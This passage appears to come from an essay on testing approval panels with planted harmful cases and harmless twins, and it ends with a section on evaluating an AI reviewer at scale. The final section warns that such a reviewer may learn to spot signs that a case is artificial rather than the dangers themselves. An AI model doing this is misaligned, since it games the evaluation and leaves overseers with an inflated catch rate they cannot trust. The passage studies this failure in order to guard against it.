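Rarity could even have the opposite effect on a committee. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted things into categories without being told whether they were right. As one category became rare, people began to include borderline examples in it that they had previously left out. In one of the original experiments, by Levari and colleagues, participants began to reject harmless research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

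An approval panel's work is more like that task than like looking for a T among Ls, and panels also get little feedback. So a panel that rarely sees a dangerous product may start to object to trivial problems instead of missing serious ones. It could also do both, objecting to familiar trivial problems while overlooking an unfamiliar serious one.

An organisation could find out by copying the mammography study. It would send some planted cases through the normal queue and give others to the same reviewers in a session where half the cases are harmful. It would need about 80 harmful cases in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the hospital's.

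Until someone has done this, limiting feedback would be wise. In visual search, telling people after every screen whether they were right made them more reluctant to report rare targets, presumably because most of the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. A reviewer should hear about a missed planted case, but may not benefit from hearing 400 times that an approval was correct.

### Planted cases that are too easy

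A perfect score on planted cases is evidence only about the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of familiar kinds of harmful case and none of the unfamiliar kinds, and 60% of real harmful cases are familiar. Their real catch rate is then $0.6 \times 0.95 = 57\%$. If all the planted cases are familiar, the test will put it at about 95%, and planting more familiar cases won't correct the error.

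Altering real submissions makes planted cases more realistic. The tester might take the submission for an approved product that drafts medical notes and remove the step where a doctor signs them off. The rest of the file would have the length, jargon and gaps of a real one. But the tester still chooses what to change, and a reviewer may remember the original.

Dangers that reviewers missed in real work make especially useful test cases. Some of the cancers that Evans and colleagues planted came from mammograms that a radiologist had earlier judged normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight. An AI approval process could similarly plant cases based on dangers that its own reviewers or another company's had overlooked. Including these cases helps keep the test from being too easy, but a test made up only of past misses would be harder than real work and would underestimate the catch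 rate.

People who wrote the reviewers' checklist will tend to plant cases that it covers, while outsiders who have never seen it may think of harms it misses. If reviewers catch 95% of the insiders' cases but only 70% of the outsiders', the checklist probably has gaps. Even two groups of outsiders can overlook the same danger, though, and then the test won't show whether reviewers would catch it.

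Blind insertion stops reviewers from giving planted cases special attention, but it is hard to do in a company where the panel knows most of the product teams. A real team would have to present the planted case and answer questions about it convincingly. If reviewers recognise a quarter of the planted cases and block all of those, but catch only 60% of the rest, their measured catch rate will be 70%. The organisation could ask reviewers afterwards which cases they suspected were planted. It should ask about real cases too, because a reviewer who suspects every case will seem to have recognised every planted one.

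None of this measures false alarms. For that, each harmful case needs a harmless twin, which differs only in the dangerous feature. Suppose a panel reviews 40 pairs:

| Result for the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Blocked the harmful case and approved its twin | 22 |
| Blocked both | 14 |
| Approved both | 3 |
| Approved the harmful case and blocked its twin | 1 |

The panel blocked 36 of the 40 harmful cases (90%), but it also blocked 15 of the 40 safe twins, so in many pairs it was probably reacting to something other than the danger. GAO's test had no safe twin. The two boards that rejected its study may have recognised the risk to patients, or they may reject any study that badly prepared. A safe study with equally poor paperwork would have helped show which.

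Reviewers will notice if twins arrive close together, so the two cases should go to different panels or be submitted several months apart. Harmless twins also can't show the false alarm rate for ordinary work, because they are built to resemble dangerous cases and are therefore harder to judge than most harmless cases.

### Testing an AI reviewer on thousands of cases

Several of these difficulties disappear if an AI system does the reviewing. It can read 10,000 planted cases without delaying a real one. If it keeps no memory between reviews, it won't recognise a case's twin or grow used to harmless products. An organisation can also rerun the whole set whenever the developer updates the model, which would be impractical with a human panel.

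With that many cases, sampling error is very small. But the test could still overstate the AI's catch rate if the planted cases are slightly too easy. For example, the AI might catch 90% of the planted cases but only 85% of real harmful ones.

| Planted cases | 95% interval for the catch rate | Does it include the real rate of 85%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% to 94% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | No |
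| 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% | No |

The larger tests are more precise about planted cases but more misleading about real ones, because the uncertainty interval reflects only chance variation in which planted cases the tester drew, not how those cases differ from real submissions.

Even the precision may be overstated if the cases resemble each other. Nobody will write 10,000 submissions by hand, so a tester will probably have another AI produce variations on a smaller number of ideas. Suppose it makes 100 versions of each of 100 ideas, and results for the same idea are as correlated as in the templated mathematics test described earlier (0.74). The 10,000 cases then provide about as much information as 135 independent ones, and the margin of error is 5 percentage points instead of 0.6. Adding more ideas would reduce it far more than adding more versions of each.

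A large test is more useful for measuring each kind of harm separately. Suppose the AI catches 98% of cases that copy past incidents, 90% of familiar harms in new kinds of product, and 40% of harms that depend on new abilities. The overall catch rate depends on how common each kind is:

| | Copies of past incidents | Familiar harms, new products | New abilities | Overall catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
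| Mix of planted cases | 70% | 20% | 10% | 91% |
| Possible mix of real harmful cases | 30% | 30% | 40% | 72% |

The organisation could know all three rates to within one percentage point and still have an overall estimate that is off by 19 points, because it has to guess the real mix of cases. It could at least use the separate rates to decide to send anything with new abilities to a human panel.

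The AI may also detect signs that a case is artificial, such as an unusually tidy file or a danger stated too plainly. If its developer has trained it on earlier planted cases, it may have learned to detect those signs rather than the dangers. The organisation should keep some cases that neither the developer nor the model has seen, and replace them after use.

A few real harmful cases are the best check on these tests. Suppose the AI catches 99% of the planted cases, but experts re-read a sample of both approved and blocked files and find six real harmful cases, of which the AI caught only three. If its catch rate for real cases were also 99%, it would catch three or fewer out of six only about once in 50,000 tries. Six real cases are too few to measure the catch rate, but they are enough to show that the thousands of planted ones were too easy.
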